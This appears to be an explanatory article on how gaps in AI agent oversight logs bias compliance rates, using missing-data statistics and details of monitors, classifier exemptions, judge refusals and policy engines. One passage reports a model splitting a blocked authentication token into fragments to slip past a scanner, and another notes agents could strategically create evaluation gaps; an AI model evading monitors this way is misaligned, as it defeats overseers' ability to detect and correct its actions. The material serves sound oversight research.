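# Biased safety statistics when oversight systems skip the hardest agent actions

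## What an oversight log records and how a compliance rate is computed

An AI agent is a software system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out by taking actions such as querying databases, editing files, running commands, sending messages or moving money. A language model chooses these actions while the task is running, so nobody can list them in advance. Organisations that deploy agents therefore check the agents' actions against a policy, a set of rules about what an agent may do. They record the results in an oversight log and often summarise the log as a single figure, the compliance rate.

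Some actions usually go through without a judgement from any person or program, and the standard calculation of the compliance rate leaves them out. This does little harm if the skipped actions resemble the rest, but if they are mostly deletions and payments, the rate describes only the easy part of the agent's work.

### What counts as one action

The smallest unit in common use is the tool call, a single request from the model to an outside program. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a system for checking these calls before they run, defines an action by seven items: its type (such as a file deletion or a database query), the name of the tool, a written description, the parameters, the raw content (such as a command's text), an optional session identifier and a time. A command that deletes a thousand files is still one tool call and makes one entry.

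At the other extreme, the unit is a whole session, from the user's request to the point where the agent stops. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that the violations organisations worry about arise from sequences of steps. Reading a customer database is innocuous, but reading it and then emailing someone outside the company may be a leak, which a reviewer can't tell from either step alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case in which an internal model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two fragments and reassembled them while its program ran, so that the scanner never received the whole string. If each call in such a session were judged separately, the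 log could show every one as compliant.

The compliance rate depends on the unit counted, even when each violation is a single call. If 100 sessions have 50 calls each, and ten of the sessions contain one violating call, then 99.8% of calls comply but only 90% of sessions do. Counting by call also gives long sessions more weight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's customers, and notes that work with many sequential calls, such as repeated file edits, is overrepresented. It used the tool call as its unit partly because Anthropic had no reliable way to link customers' separate requests into sessions. It estimates that only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, so a compliance rate over all such calls would almost entirely reflect reversible actions.

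An analyst has to define the unit being counted and the types of action that qualify before a compliance rate means anything. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) restricts the count to policy-relevant actions: tool invocations, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents. Even with such a list, a large number of harmless file reads will raise the rate without any improvement in the agent's behaviour.

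### Evaluators and log entries

An evaluator decides whether an action complied with the policy or violated it, and that finding is called a verdict. Some evaluators are fixed rules. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes C-Trace, a monitor that applies rules derived from European data protection law. One rule stops a marketing email unless the session already contains a recorded consent to marketing, and a user's remark that "I already consented" does not count. Other evaluators are classifiers (models trained to sort actions into categories), model judges (general language models that receive the action and the policy and return a finding) or people. Deployments often use several evaluators in sequence. In *AgentTrust*, the possible results are allow, warn, block and review, and "review" sends the action to a person or a second policy.

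A log can show that a tool call was allowed to run without showing that it was judged compliant. Anthropic's product documentation describes one log field for whether a tool call was accepted or rejected and another for the source of that decision, which can be configuration, a hook (a script the operator attaches) or one of several kinds of user decision. An acceptance that came from configuration may mean only that a standing setting let the tool run. The documentation for Cowork, the company's agent product, lists a separate field for a classifier's verdict and notes that some calls in automatic mode have no such verdict. Counting every accepted call as compliant therefore treats missing verdicts as favourable ones.

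A usable log entry needs much more than the verdict. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says a record should connect the initiating request, the permission scope, the relevant policy, the tool call, the data touched, the time, the validation and any escalation. It adds that a record marked "verified" should also identify the validator, the evidence it used, how separate it was from the agent and when it stopped checking.

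Missing fields can make a verdict impossible. Nian and colleagues give machine-checkable rules three possible results: comply, violate and undecidable. If a rule requires prior approval for a tool and no relevant record has an approval field, the result is undecidable, however many events the log contains. An undecidable action belongs with the other actions that lack a verdict.

### Unevaluated, blocked and declined actions

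Logs often lump together three kinds of entry that have no ordinary verdict on a completed action. They need different treatment.

An **unevaluated action** is one that the agent carried out but that has no verdict in the log. A transfer that went through, for example, either complied or did not, and a reviewer with enough time and evidence could still establish which. Verdicts go missing for many reasons, including sampling, timeouts, and evaluators that look at an action but abstain.

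A **blocked action** has no outcome because the monitor stopped it, as with the transfer, though the log may hold a finding about the proposal. A block does not always imply a violation. According to Anthropic, Cowork denies a call when the check cannot run or cannot finish. A technical failure that leaves an action unevaluated in one system can therefore block it in another, without an evaluator having found anything wrong in either case.

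Whether a compliance rate should include blocked actions depends on what it is meant to measure. Suppose an agent proposes 100 transfers, a monitor correctly blocks ten as violations, and the other 90 comply. The compliance rate is 100% for completed transfers, which measures the agent and monitor together, and 90% for proposed transfers, which measures the agent alone. So that both rates can be computed, Kahani and colleagues store an audit trace of every event the monitor observed and an accepted trace that leaves out the blocked ones. The accepted trace alone can mislead an auditor. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent retries with altered content and gets a person's approval. If the log omits the blocked attempt, the auditor cannot tell whether the email complied from the start or got around the policy.

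A **declined action** is one the agent itself chose not to take, for instance when a user asks for a customer's private address and the agent refuses. The log records the refusal, so treating it as missing data is wrong, however an analyst scores it. Kahani and colleagues accordingly label such dialogues "model-refused", separate from "blocked", "succeeded" (a violation got past the monitor) and "benign". An analyst may count refusals as compliant, count them as failures where the policy required the agent to act, or report them separately.

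ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the international body that harmonises drug-trial rules, draws a similar distinction. It defines missing data as data that would be meaningful for the quantity under study but were not collected, and separates them from data that do not exist, such as measurements after a patient has died. An unevaluated transfer resembles a blood test that nobody took, while a blocked transfer is closer to a test scheduled for after the patient's death. The guideline also calls for investigators to define the quantity they are estimating before the trial starts, because that definition determines which gaps count as missing data.

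### Coverage and the two rates

Three quantities describe a log with gaps in it:

- Coverage = actions with a verdict ÷ all actions
- Reported compliance rate = compliant verdicts ÷ all verdicts
- True compliance rate = actions that in fact complied ÷ all actions

The log directly gives coverage and the reported compliance rate, but it gives the true rate only if coverage is 100% and the verdicts are correct.

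The example log is an invented record of 100,000 tool calls that an agent carried out. Blocked and declined actions are counted separately. Every call has an entry, but some entries have no verdict. 80,000 calls are routine and 20,000 are high-stakes, meaning production changes, deletions and outbound transfers. Verdicts are assumed to be correct unless stated otherwise. The last two rows of the table give information that a reader could not get from the log. In this example, 2,000 of the 10,000 unevaluated actions are violations.

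| | Routine | High-stakes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Evaluated | 78,000 | 12,000 | 90,000 |
| Coverage | 97.5% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Violations found | 156 | 744 | 900 |
| Reported compliance rate | 99.8% | 93.8% | 99.0% |
| Unevaluated | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Violations among the unevaluated | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| True compliance rate | 99.8% | 86.5% | 97.1% |

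The reported compliance rate is 99.0%, or 89,100 compliant verdicts out of 90,000. The agent committed 2,900 violations, of which oversight found 900, so the true compliance rate is 97.1%. The true violation rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the reported 1.0%. Nearly all of the difference comes from high-stakes actions. The overall coverage of 90% averages near-complete checking of routine work with 60% checking of the actions that matter most.

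### Rubin's classes of missing data

How much missing verdicts distort the compliance rate depends on why they are missing. The standard vocabulary goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst may ignore the process that caused data to go missing. The three classes of missing data that grew out of this work concern the probability that a value is present. For an oversight log, let R = 1 if an action has a verdict, let Y = 1 if the action complied, and let X be the features in the log entry, such as the type of action, the tool and the time.

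Verdicts are **missing completely at random** (MCAR) if P(R = 1 | X, Y) is the same for every action. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* compares this to a weighing scale that ran out of batteries. For example, the operator might send a randomly chosen 90% of all actions to the evaluator. The evaluated actions are then a fair sample of the whole, so the reported rate is off only by chance.

Verdicts are **missing at random** if P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X), meaning that the chance of a verdict being recorded may depend on an action's recorded features but, given those features, not on whether the action was compliant. Despite the name, the gaps can be very uneven. If reviewers can handle only 60% of high-stakes actions and choose them by lottery, high-stakes actions lack verdicts far more often than routine ones, and the overall reported rate gives too much weight to routine actions. Within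 each type, though, the evaluated actions still represent the unevaluated ones.

Verdicts are **missing not at random** if the probability that a verdict is missing still depends on Y once X is known. The standard example is a scale that fails more often when weighing heavy objects. Similarly, a model judge might abstain when the purpose of a transfer is unclear, and unclear transfers might be violations more often than clear ones. If the log has no field for clarity of purpose, nothing recorded accounts for the pattern. With that field, the same judge could produce verdicts that are missing at random. The type of missingness therefore depends on both what the log records and how the evaluator behaves.

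Authors use these terms differently. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin wrote of data being "observed at random" and did not mention "missing completely at random" in his paper. They also found that later writers often cited Rubin for a stronger condition than his. Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually arose, while the stronger condition, used in the definitions above, covers every pattern that could have arisen. Some statisticians also count data as missing completely at random when the gaps depend on background features such as action type, which the strict definition above rules out.

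### Why the log cannot show which class applies

A log can be used to rule out the most convenient class of missing data, in which verdicts are missing completely at random. If that were true of the example log, coverage would be about equal for both types of action, but it is 97.5% for one and 60% for the other, a gap far too wide to be due to chance.

The log's counts cannot distinguish the remaining two classes. For the high-stakes actions, the log contains 11,256 compliant verdicts, 744 violations and 8,000 blanks. One possibility is that 6.2% of the actions are violations and every action had a 60% chance of a verdict, in which case the blanks contain 496 violations. Another, which is true in this example, is that 13.5% are violations and that violating actions had a 27.5% chance of a verdict, against 65.1% for compliant ones. The blanks then contain 1,960 violations. Both possibilities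 fit the counts exactly because there are three unknowns (the violation rate and the two chances of a verdict), while the counts, which must add up to 20,000, provide only two independent facts. A longer log from the same system would give more precise estimates of those two facts but would not add a third.

If we also assume that the blanks for routine actions are missing at random, we estimate that they contain 4 violations instead of 40. For the whole log, we then estimate 500 hidden violations and a compliance rate of 98.6%, while the actual rate is 97.1%.

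Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that for any model in which values are missing not at random, there is one in which they are missing at random that fits the observed data equally well. The two models differ only in their predictions for the unobserved values. Statistical tests for the distinction exist, but Molenberghs and colleagues stress that the results hold only if the assumed alternative model is right, which the observed data cannot fully verify. In the example log, finding out whether there are 496 or 1,960 hidden high-stakes violations requires judging some of the 8,000 blanks or learning from outside the log how they came to be skipped.

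## How an agent's action ends up without a verdict

Suppose an agent is about to run a shell command that deletes a folder of old invoices. In a typical deployment, fixed rules decide whether the command needs checking. If it does, a sampling step may still skip it. Otherwise, a classifier or model judge reads the command along with part of the session, and a person handles whatever the judge leaves undecided. The command can end up without a verdict at any of these steps and, in many systems, still run.

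The reported compliance rate is too high if violations are more common among unevaluated actions than among evaluated ones, and too low if they are less common. Most gaps in evaluation are by-products of cost and engineering, but an agent that can influence whether evaluators see its actions can also create gaps strategically.

### Exemption by rule

Checking every file read with a language model would be slow and expensive, so operators exempt whole classes of action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a well-documented case. In its auto mode, a classifier takes the user's place in approving actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

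- **Tier 1** covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, plus whatever the user's own settings always allow. These actions skip the classifier.
- **Tier 2** covers writes and edits to files inside the project directory. They also skip the classifier, because developers can review them later through version control.
- **Tier 3** covers everything else, including shell commands, web fetches, external tools, the launching of subagents (helper agents) and file operations outside the project. The classifier judges these before they run.

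The invoice deletion is a shell command, so it would normally reach the classifier. Most actions do not.

Anthropic's current documentation adds exceptions. Writes to certain protected locations go to the classifier even if a user's rule allows them. Commands that would wipe a critical location, such as the user's home folder, skip the classifier by default, but Claude Code never approves them automatically. The actions without a classifier verdict therefore include the most harmless ones and a few of the most destructive. In a setting called Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once and does not check the calls inside it, so an analyst who counts by tool call will find many calls that share one verdict.

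Exempting low-risk actions makes the reported compliance rate too low. Suppose the operator of the example log had exempted all 80,000 routine actions and the evaluator had judged all 20,000 high-stakes ones. The evaluator would have found 2,704 violations, for a reported rate of 86.5%, when the true rate for the whole log is 97.1%. With only the 12,000 high-stakes verdicts that the log contains, the reported rate would be 93.8%, which is still too low even though the evaluator missed most of the high-stakes violations.

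The two errors can also cancel out. If the evaluator had judged those 12,000 high-stakes actions and about 14,700 typical routine ones, the reported rate would have matched the true rate of 97.1%, but 1,960 high-stakes violations would still have gone undetected. An analyst therefore has to establish the direction of the bias for each log, and a correct overall rate doesn't prove that the coverage was sound.

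Whether an exempt action is low-risk also depends on the policy. Claude Code's tiers mostly reflect how much damage an action can do and how easily a developer can undo it. An organisation mainly concerned with confidentiality might see file reads as the hard cases, since a read can expose customer records without changing anything.

Users also write their own exemptions, which tend to cover riskier actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Among all active command-line users, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice allow nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If the broad rules stayed active in auto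 mode, the classifier would never check the commands most capable of causing damage. Auto mode therefore sets them aside and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter, though Anthropic concedes that its list of broad rules will inevitably be incomplete.

### Activity outside the monitored systems

Some actions are never evaluated because they happen outside monitoring. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, and IT Brief Australia reports that less than 0.1% of their traffic is unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups.

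Leaving 0.1% of traffic unmonitored can barely change a compliance rate. If the agent in the example log had taken another 100 actions outside the log, and every one had been a violation, the true rate would have fallen only from 97.1% to 97.0%. But that 0.1% of traffic could carry a much larger share of the risk. People may build custom setups because their work is unusual, and one unmonitored action on a production system can do more harm than thousands of monitored edits.

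Unlogged actions are harder to notice than other unevaluated actions, which normally leave a log entry with a blank verdict. Coverage calculated from the log is too high because the denominator omits unlogged actions. To find them, an analyst has to compare the log with a second record, such as network traffic or the bills for model use.

Some systems report what an agent did only afterwards. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang (2026) classifies the ways a governance system can attach to an agent. Code embedded in the agent's software can stop an action before it takes effect. An "observer" connection only receives records once the action is over, and Wang labels approvals under such connections "observe-only". An evaluator can still judge such an action later if the record contains enough detail. Otherwise the action stays unevaluated because of how the operator connected the agent,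 which may have nothing to do with how risky the action was.

### Sampling to save cost

Operators who can't evaluate every action often evaluate a sample. Random sampling doesn't systematically bias the statistics, and if sampling rates differ between types of action, an analyst who knows the rates can correct for the uneven coverage.

Many operators instead review the actions that look most worth checking. For example, OpenAI's LASER combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluation. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are. If the selection works, the sample contains a higher share of violations than the rest of the traffic, so a compliance rate calculated from it is too low.

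A fixed budget can bias the rate in the other direction. A model judge costs more to run on a long transcript than on a short one, so an operator who wants the most verdicts for the money will favour short sessions. If long sessions contain the more difficult work, the sample leans towards easy actions and the rate comes out too high. Readers can't tell the direction of the bias from the word "sampled" in a report, so the selection rule matters as much as the sample size.

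Checking in stages does not by itself leave any action without a verdict. Claude Code's classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about the actions flagged in that first stage. An action that passes the first stage still has a verdict, reached with less reasoning.

### Checks that fail to finish

An action may reach the evaluator and still not receive a verdict. Anthropic's error documentation for Claude Code describes several ways this can happen in auto mode.

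| What goes wrong | What happens |
|---|---|
| The classifier is overloaded, unreachable or too slow | The action does not run, and the agent usually retries |
| The classifier's answer is unreadable | The action does not run, and a retry usually succeeds |
| The conversation is too long for the classifier | The user gets a prompt in an interactive session; in an unattended run the action generally does not run |
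| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request | The action does not run, and retrying does not help |
| The classifier is unavailable to review a subagent's finished work | The main agent receives the subagent's report with a note to verify the work |

In the first four cases, Claude Code does not run the action without some form of approval, so the failure mostly results in blocked actions, as in Cowork. In the last case, the subagent has already acted. The classifier will normally have checked the subagent's riskier actions one by one, but the review of its work as a whole is missing.

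A verdict can also lapse if an operator's script changes the action after the server has reviewed it. The review no longer covers what would run, so Claude Code denies the action. If the user switches permission modes while a check is pending, Claude Code discards any verdict that the new mode would not have requested.

A server outage prevents verdicts on easy and hard actions alike, so the missing verdicts are close to missing completely at random, or at least missing at random if the log records the time. Length limits prevent verdicts on actions late in long sessions, which are more likely to involve complicated tasks. A timeout can result from a busy server or a long transcript. An analyst who finds only "check failed" in the log cannot tell which of these happened.

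Shortening a long conversation can let the classifier give a verdict again, but it can also remove evidence. The classifier treats a user's instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions. Anthropic warns that automatic shortening may delete the message containing that instruction, in which case the classifier judges the action without it. Judges also become less accurate on long transcripts, even when the whole text fits in their context window.

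Unreadable answers are more common on some tasks than others. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether 25 model judges gave the same verdict when the same request was reworded. Their benchmark has 880 items across four tasks, and a strict parser marked any completed answer outside the permitted labels as malformed. No judge's malformed rate exceeded 0.8% when the task was to rate a summary's coherence from one to five. When the judges chose which of two passages better answered a medical query, the rate reached 9.2% for Gemma 4 31B and 22.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

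The wording of the request also affected how often answers were malformed. On the medical task, 32.7% of Sonnet's answers were malformed in one set of wordings and 12.2% in the other. Some wordings did not insist on a one-word answer, which may explain much of the difference. An operator can therefore change the number of missing verdicts by editing the judge's instructions, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

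### Judges that refuse the material

A model that judges whether an action was harmful has to read about it, and safety training or a provider's filter may stop the model from answering. Bellibatlu and colleagues counted these refusals separately from malformed answers. In 1,000 calls on the medical task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed answers. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of its calls, and the other 23 judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, refused none.

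An evaluation program that put refusals and malformed answers in one category would report that Sonnet failed to follow the answer format 41.7% of the time. The two failures need different fixes, because clearer formatting instructions won't help with a refusal. However, the study counted a refusal only when the model's provider flagged one, so it would count a judge's refusal in ordinary prose as a malformed answer.

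Refusals also leave different judges scoring different items. Only 187 of the 250 medical items were answered by all three Claude models under both wordings. When Bellibatlu and colleagues recalculated their results on those shared items, the estimates moved by less than 0.01. They still argue that the answers are not missing at random, partly because a change of wording can determine whether a judge answers. Without assumptions about the missing answers, Sonnet's rate of agreement with itself across wordings could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746.

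Claude Code has a similar weakness. According to Anthropic, when auto mode sends a conversation to the classifier, content from earlier in that conversation can trigger a safety filter. Retrying sends the same content and triggers the filter again, so one sensitive passage can leave many later actions without verdicts, even unrelated ones. Before version 2.1.225, the agent received the same rejection message for these refusals as for a real block, so a log based on that message would have recorded the refusals as classifier verdicts.

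Judges probably refuse to assess sensitive actions more often than routine ones, but a sensitive action isn't necessarily a violation. In *JudgeSense*, the refusals came on the medical items, which were questions and passages about COVID-19, and the study did not vary how harmful these were. Its results show that refusals can cluster by topic and differ greatly between judges, but not that judges refuse more often when an agent has broken a rule. In an oversight log, judges might refuse to assess legitimate security testing as well as real attacks, so the measured violation rate could be too high or too low.

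### Evaluators that can answer "cannot tell"

Some operators let a judge say that it lacks the evidence to decide, so that it doesn't have to guess. Lee, Park and Im (2026) measured what happens when judges get this option in *MM-JudgeBias*. Each judge scored a response to a question about an image on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers then altered the input, either by removing or swapping evidence the judge needed or by making a harmless change, such as a small visual change to the image. A good judge should lower its score when needed evidence is removed or swapped, and keep the same score after a harmless change.

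Lee and colleagues reran the altered items with three judges that could answer "N/A" instead of giving a score. The judges used the option on 17.2%, 26.1% and 6.5% of items overall, but the rates varied widely by type of alteration.

| Alteration | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image blanked out | 8.8% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Question removed | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
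| Both removed | 87.3% | 95.6% | 20.1% |
| Unrelated question substituted | 0.0% | 22.6% | 18.6% |
| Unrelated image substituted | 4.0% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| Harmless changes (average) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

When the judges abstained, it was almost always on items with missing or contradictory evidence. This is reasonable, but the scored items no longer represent the whole set. The judges were also inconsistent about what they could not assess. GPT-5 mini still gave a score more than 90% of the time when the image was blanked out, although the questions had been designed to require the image.

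When Lee and colleagues excluded the abstentions, overall reliability scores changed only slightly, for instance from 0.660 to 0.607 for Qwen3-VL. That average includes the harmless changes, on which the judges hardly ever abstained. On the items with evidence removed, Qwen3-VL's score fell from 0.377 to 0.176. This score measures how far a judge marks a response down when the evidence for it disappears (the maximum is 1). It probably fell in part because the judge abstained on many of the items it had previously marked down, leaving those where it failed to notice the problem. The judges also received a different prompt in the second run, so the exclusions may not explain the whole change.

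The experiment used questions about images, and the researchers deliberately removed the evidence. In an oversight log, evidence is often missing for ordinary reasons, such as an external tool that returns no record of what it did. Abstentions will then be concentrated on that tool's actions. They make the reported rate too high only if those actions are more likely than others to be violations, which can't be determined from the abstentions alone.

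### Inconclusive results from rules and policy engines

Fixed rules can also fail to reach a verdict, even when the software works perfectly. Runtime verification is a technique that checks a running program's events against rules written in formal logic. Since the program has not finished, a common approach uses three values. After some finite sequence of events, the result is

- **true** if every possible continuation would satisfy the rule,
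- **false** if no possible continuation would satisfy it, and
- **inconclusive** otherwise.

A prohibition such as "never email customer data outside the company" is violated at the first forbidden email, but it can't be judged satisfied while the session might continue, because the next action could break it. An obligation such as "delete the temporary copy at some point" is satisfied once the agent deletes the copy and stays inconclusive until then. A rule that every export must eventually lead to a deletion can never be judged satisfied or violated, since the agent could still make a new export or delete an outstanding one. Adding a deadline, such as one hour, makes a violation detectable.

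Inconclusive results do not fit easily into a compliance rate. If an analyst drops them, the prohibition on outside emails can only produce violations, so its reported compliance rate is 0% after the first one. If the analyst counts them as compliant, an agent that never deletes its temporary copies is scored as fully compliant. Once a session has definitely ended, the analyst can settle both rules. The agent obeyed the prohibition if it sent no outside emails, and it broke the obligation if a temporary copy still exists. Sessions that crash or drop out of the log remain a problem, because nobody knows whether the agent would have met its outstanding obligations.

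Access-policy engines decide whether a user or program may do something. Under XACML, an open standard for such policies, an engine returns one of four results: permit, deny, indeterminate or not applicable. "Indeterminate" means that the engine could not complete the evaluation, perhaps because the request lacked a necessary attribute or a network error prevented it from fetching a policy. "Not applicable" means that no policy covered the request.

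Whether the action then runs depends on the component that enforces the decision. Under the standard, a deny-biased component allows only requests that receive a "permit", while a permit-biased component blocks only those that receive a "deny". A permit-biased component therefore lets indeterminate and not-applicable actions run without any finding that they comply.

An indeterminate action that runs counts as unevaluated, much like the "undecidable" results that Nian and colleagues describe. It is less clear whether a not-applicable action does. If the organisation really has no rule on the subject, the action cannot have broken one, and the analyst may leave it out of the count. But an engine will also return "not applicable" for a new tool that nobody has written a policy for yet. Such gaps involve unfamiliar actions, and an organisation has little evidence about whether those are safe.

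### Human queues that expire

Systems often send the actions they cannot settle to a person. Reviewers have limited time, and an operator may set a deadline so that the agent does not wait forever. When the deadline passes, the result depends on whether the approval step can hold the action back. Wang makes this explicit by labelling how enforceable each approval is. An expired request can leave the action blocked if there is a gate before execution, but without a gate the action may already have happened and is left unevaluated.

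The missing verdicts are likely to be for hard actions, since the easy ones rarely reach a person. If reviewers clear the quick cases first, the cases that need investigation expire. If they start with the most serious cases, the less serious ones expire, and the reported rate for the queue will tend to be too low.

Pressure to clear a queue can also lead reviewers to approve actions without reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, and suggests that many users approve the prompts by reflex. Reflexive approvals raise coverage but add little information.

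Reviewers who take the easiest cases first could produce the pattern in the example log, where violating high-stakes actions were much less likely than compliant ones to receive a verdict. An analyst might be able to account for some of that difference if the log recorded how long each case had waited and how difficult it looked on arrival.

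## How far unevaluated actions can shift a compliance rate

How far unevaluated actions shift a compliance rate depends on their share of all actions and on how much more often they break the policy than evaluated actions do. Even when almost every action is evaluated, the measured rate of rare violations can be badly wrong.

### The basic identity

The algebra is simpler with violation rates, which are 100% minus the compliance rates. Let f be coverage, E the violation rate among evaluated actions and U the violation rate among unevaluated ones. The true violation rate averages E and U in proportion to their shares of the log:

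true rate = f × E + (1 − f) × U

The reported violation rate is just E. Subtracting it from both sides gives the error:

true rate − reported rate = (1 − f) × (U − E)

The error is the unevaluated share times the difference between the violation rates of unevaluated and evaluated actions. This holds for any log, regardless of why actions went unevaluated, as long as the recorded verdicts are correct. In the example log, the error is 0.10 × (20% − 1%) = 1.9 percentage points, so the true violation rate is 2.9%, not 1.0%. The error is negative if the unevaluated actions are safer, as with exempt file reads.

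The identity also holds within each type of action. For routine actions, the error is 0.025 × (2% − 0.2%), or less than 0.05 percentage points. For high-stakes actions, it is 0.40 × (24.5% − 6.2%), or 7.3 points.

Correcting for the uneven mix of action types, which gave the earlier estimate of 500 hidden violations, removes only 0.4 of the overall 1.9 points. The other 1.5 come from differences between evaluated and unevaluated actions of the same type.

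### Meng's version of the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the same error as a product of three terms:

reported rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across all actions in the log, between having a verdict and being a violation. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. The middle term depends only on coverage. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the outcome, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no outcome with true rate p.

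To derive the formula, let R be 1 for an action with a verdict and 0 otherwise, as before, and let V be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

1. The reported rate is the average of R × V over the whole log, divided by the average of R, which is f.
2. Subtracting the average of V, which is the true rate, leaves the covariance of R and V divided by f.
3. A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)).
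4. Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f), and the formula follows.

For the example log, √(0.1/0.9) is 0.333 and σ is √(0.029 × 0.971), or 0.168. An error of −1.9 points then requires a correlation of about −0.34. The correlation is negative because violations were less likely than compliant actions to receive a verdict. Only 31% of violations received one (900 of 2,900), compared with 92% of compliant actions (89,100 of 97,100).

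A correlation of −0.34 is large when coverage is 90% and the violation rate is 2.9%, because the lowest possible value is then −0.52, which would occur if every violation were among the unevaluated actions. The possible range depends on coverage and the violation rate, so the same correlation can be moderate in one log and near the limit in another.

The two formulas are equivalent, but the basic identity is usually easier to explain. Meng's version is useful because it separates the quality of the selection (ρ) from the quantity of data (f), so an analyst can examine how much one can compensate for the other. The analyst still cannot calculate the error from the log alone, because ρ depends on the missing verdicts.

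An analyst can sometimes borrow a correlation from a similar case where the truth later came out, such as an election. Meng estimated the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large 2016 survey, and *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) repeats the exercise for 2024. After corrections for turnout, the state figures for Trump centred on about −0.0030 in 2024, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. The bias had the same direction in both years but was about a third smaller in 2024, so a correlation from last year's audit would be only a starting estimate for this year's log, too unstable to use as a correction factor.

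### Why a longer log does not help

Both formulas contain coverage, which is a proportion, rather than the number of verdicts. If the system in the example keeps running with the same coverage and behaviour, the error stays at 1.9 points as the log grows. The confidence interval still shrinks, because the usual formula treats the verdicts as a random sample and measures only chance variation.

| Actions in the log | Verdicts | Reported violation rate | 95% confidence interval | True violation rate |
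|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 1.0% | 0.35% to 1.65% | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 1.0% | 0.93% to 1.07% | 2.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 1.0% | 0.99% to 1.01% | 2.9% |

All three intervals miss the true rate, and the longest log has the narrowest interval around the wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Meng also compares the error with the typical error of a random sample of the same size. For a fixed correlation and coverage, the ratio of the two grows with the square root of the population, which Meng calls the Law of Large Populations. For a log 100 times as long, this ratio is therefore ten times as large, even though the error in percentage points is the same.

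Another way to express the loss is the effective sample size, meaning the number of randomly chosen actions that would estimate the rate about as accurately as the log does. It is approximately f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², which gives 78 for the example log. An organisation that picked 78 actions at random and judged them correctly would, on average, be about as close to the true violation rate as it is with 90,000 verdicts. This mainly shows how weak the log is, because a sample of 78 would contain only two or three violations and is itself a poor basis for an estimate. A random sample of 1,000 would typically be off by about half a point.

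The effect of higher coverage on the error depends on which actions the operator adds. Suppose the operator in the example obtains 2,000 more verdicts, which raises coverage to 92%. If they go to the 2,000 unevaluated routine actions, the error falls from 1.90 to 1.88 points. If they go to unevaluated high-stakes actions picked at random, it falls to about 1.39. If the evaluator happens to clear 2,000 easy, compliant actions, the error rises to 1.92 points despite the higher coverage. An operator with a coverage target has an incentive to start with the easy cases, which improve the estimate least.

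Mehrhoff (2017) calculated how much of the US population a biased dataset must include to be more accurate than a random sample of 400 people. The required share is 50% at a correlation of 0.05, 80% at 0.1 and over 99% at 0.5. By the same formula, a log with the example's correlation of −0.34 would have to cover about 98% of actions.

High coverage still has value. Meng considers whether to trust a 1% survey with a 60% response rate or a self-reported dataset covering 80% of the population. If similar forces determine who is missing from each, the 80% dataset is clearly more trustworthy. The survey is better only if its selection is much less biased. An organisation overseeing agents faces the same question when it has to choose between extending automatic checks to more actions and paying people to judge a small random sample.

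### The vaccination surveys

The formulas are exact, but the true rate is usually unknown, so the error is too. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared that count with three surveys' estimates of the share of adults who had received at least one dose.

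| Survey | Responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 per week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

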